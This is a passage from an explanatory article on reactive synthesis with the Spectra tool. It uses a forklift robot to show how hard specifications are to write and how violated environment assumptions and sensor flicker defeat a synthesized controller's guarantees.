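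A specification's length is also a poor measure of the effort of writing it. The assumption that stopped the forklift was a single line, and several students found that a small change could make a realizable specification unrealizable. One team said it had to start again because its whole way of modelling the problem turned out to be wrong, whereas an ordinary program would have allowed a quick fix. Some teams, though, valued being forced to think about correctness at the beginning. The students were beginners with one semester's experience of a single tool. Experts would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but the experts who wrote the forklift's specification still made several.

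*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* calls writing the specification the largest open problem. It proposes having a language model question the user until the ambiguities are gone, or recovering a specification from a system that already runs. A recovered specification would preserve the sound design decisions in the existing code, along with any unnoticed bugs.

### Assumptions about the physical world

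The forklift's authors also had to describe the room it drove in. They first assumed that turning always clears the distance sensor:

□(turn → ○clear).

Synthesis succeeded, and the controller looked fine on inspection. On the floor, the forklift turned in a corner and stopped, because after a quarter turn it faced another wall. The assumption was then weakened so that turning only had to lead to a clear view eventually. With this version, the forklift turned once, stopped, and waited for its view to clear. This behaviour was correct under the specification, which assumed that the obstacle would eventually disappear after a single turn. In the final version, the assumption no longer guarantees a clear view if the forklift stops or drives forward, so the forklift has to keep turning or backing up until its view is clear.

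Sometimes they could not find a reasonable assumption. For example, they wanted the forklift to leave a station only after picking up cargo, which is possible only if there is cargo within reach. To express that assumption, they would have had to describe the area of each station and how the forklift could explore it, so they gave up and allowed the forklift to leave empty.

Sensor errors violated other assumptions that were true of the room itself. In a version that ran about 20 times a second, the station sensor sometimes detected a station where there was none. The forklift stopped to drop its cargo, and the next reading no longer showed a station. The specification had assumed that this reading never changes while the forklift stands still, so its guarantees no longer applied, and the forklift kept stopping forever. The distance sensor also flickered when an object was at the edge of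 its range, so the controller counted more obstacles between stations than the specification had assumed possible. From then on, the forklift drove forward without stopping for obstacles, although the first of its informal requirements was not to run into them.

A handwritten controller with a proof would have lost its guarantee at the same moment, but its programmer would probably have made it stop for an obstacle anyway. A synthesis algorithm doesn't favour sensible behaviour after an assumption fails unless somebody asks for it. Some algorithms can do this to a limited extent, such as one by Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu whose controllers tolerate a fixed number of violations. Spectra warns the user when a violation occurs at run time, but by then the robot's guarantee no longer holds.

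Maoz and Ringert learned that the sensor flickers when they drove the forklift robot around. No procedure that works only on formulas could have discovered this. Their other version, which paused for two seconds after every action, got more reliable readings because it took them while the robot was standing still.
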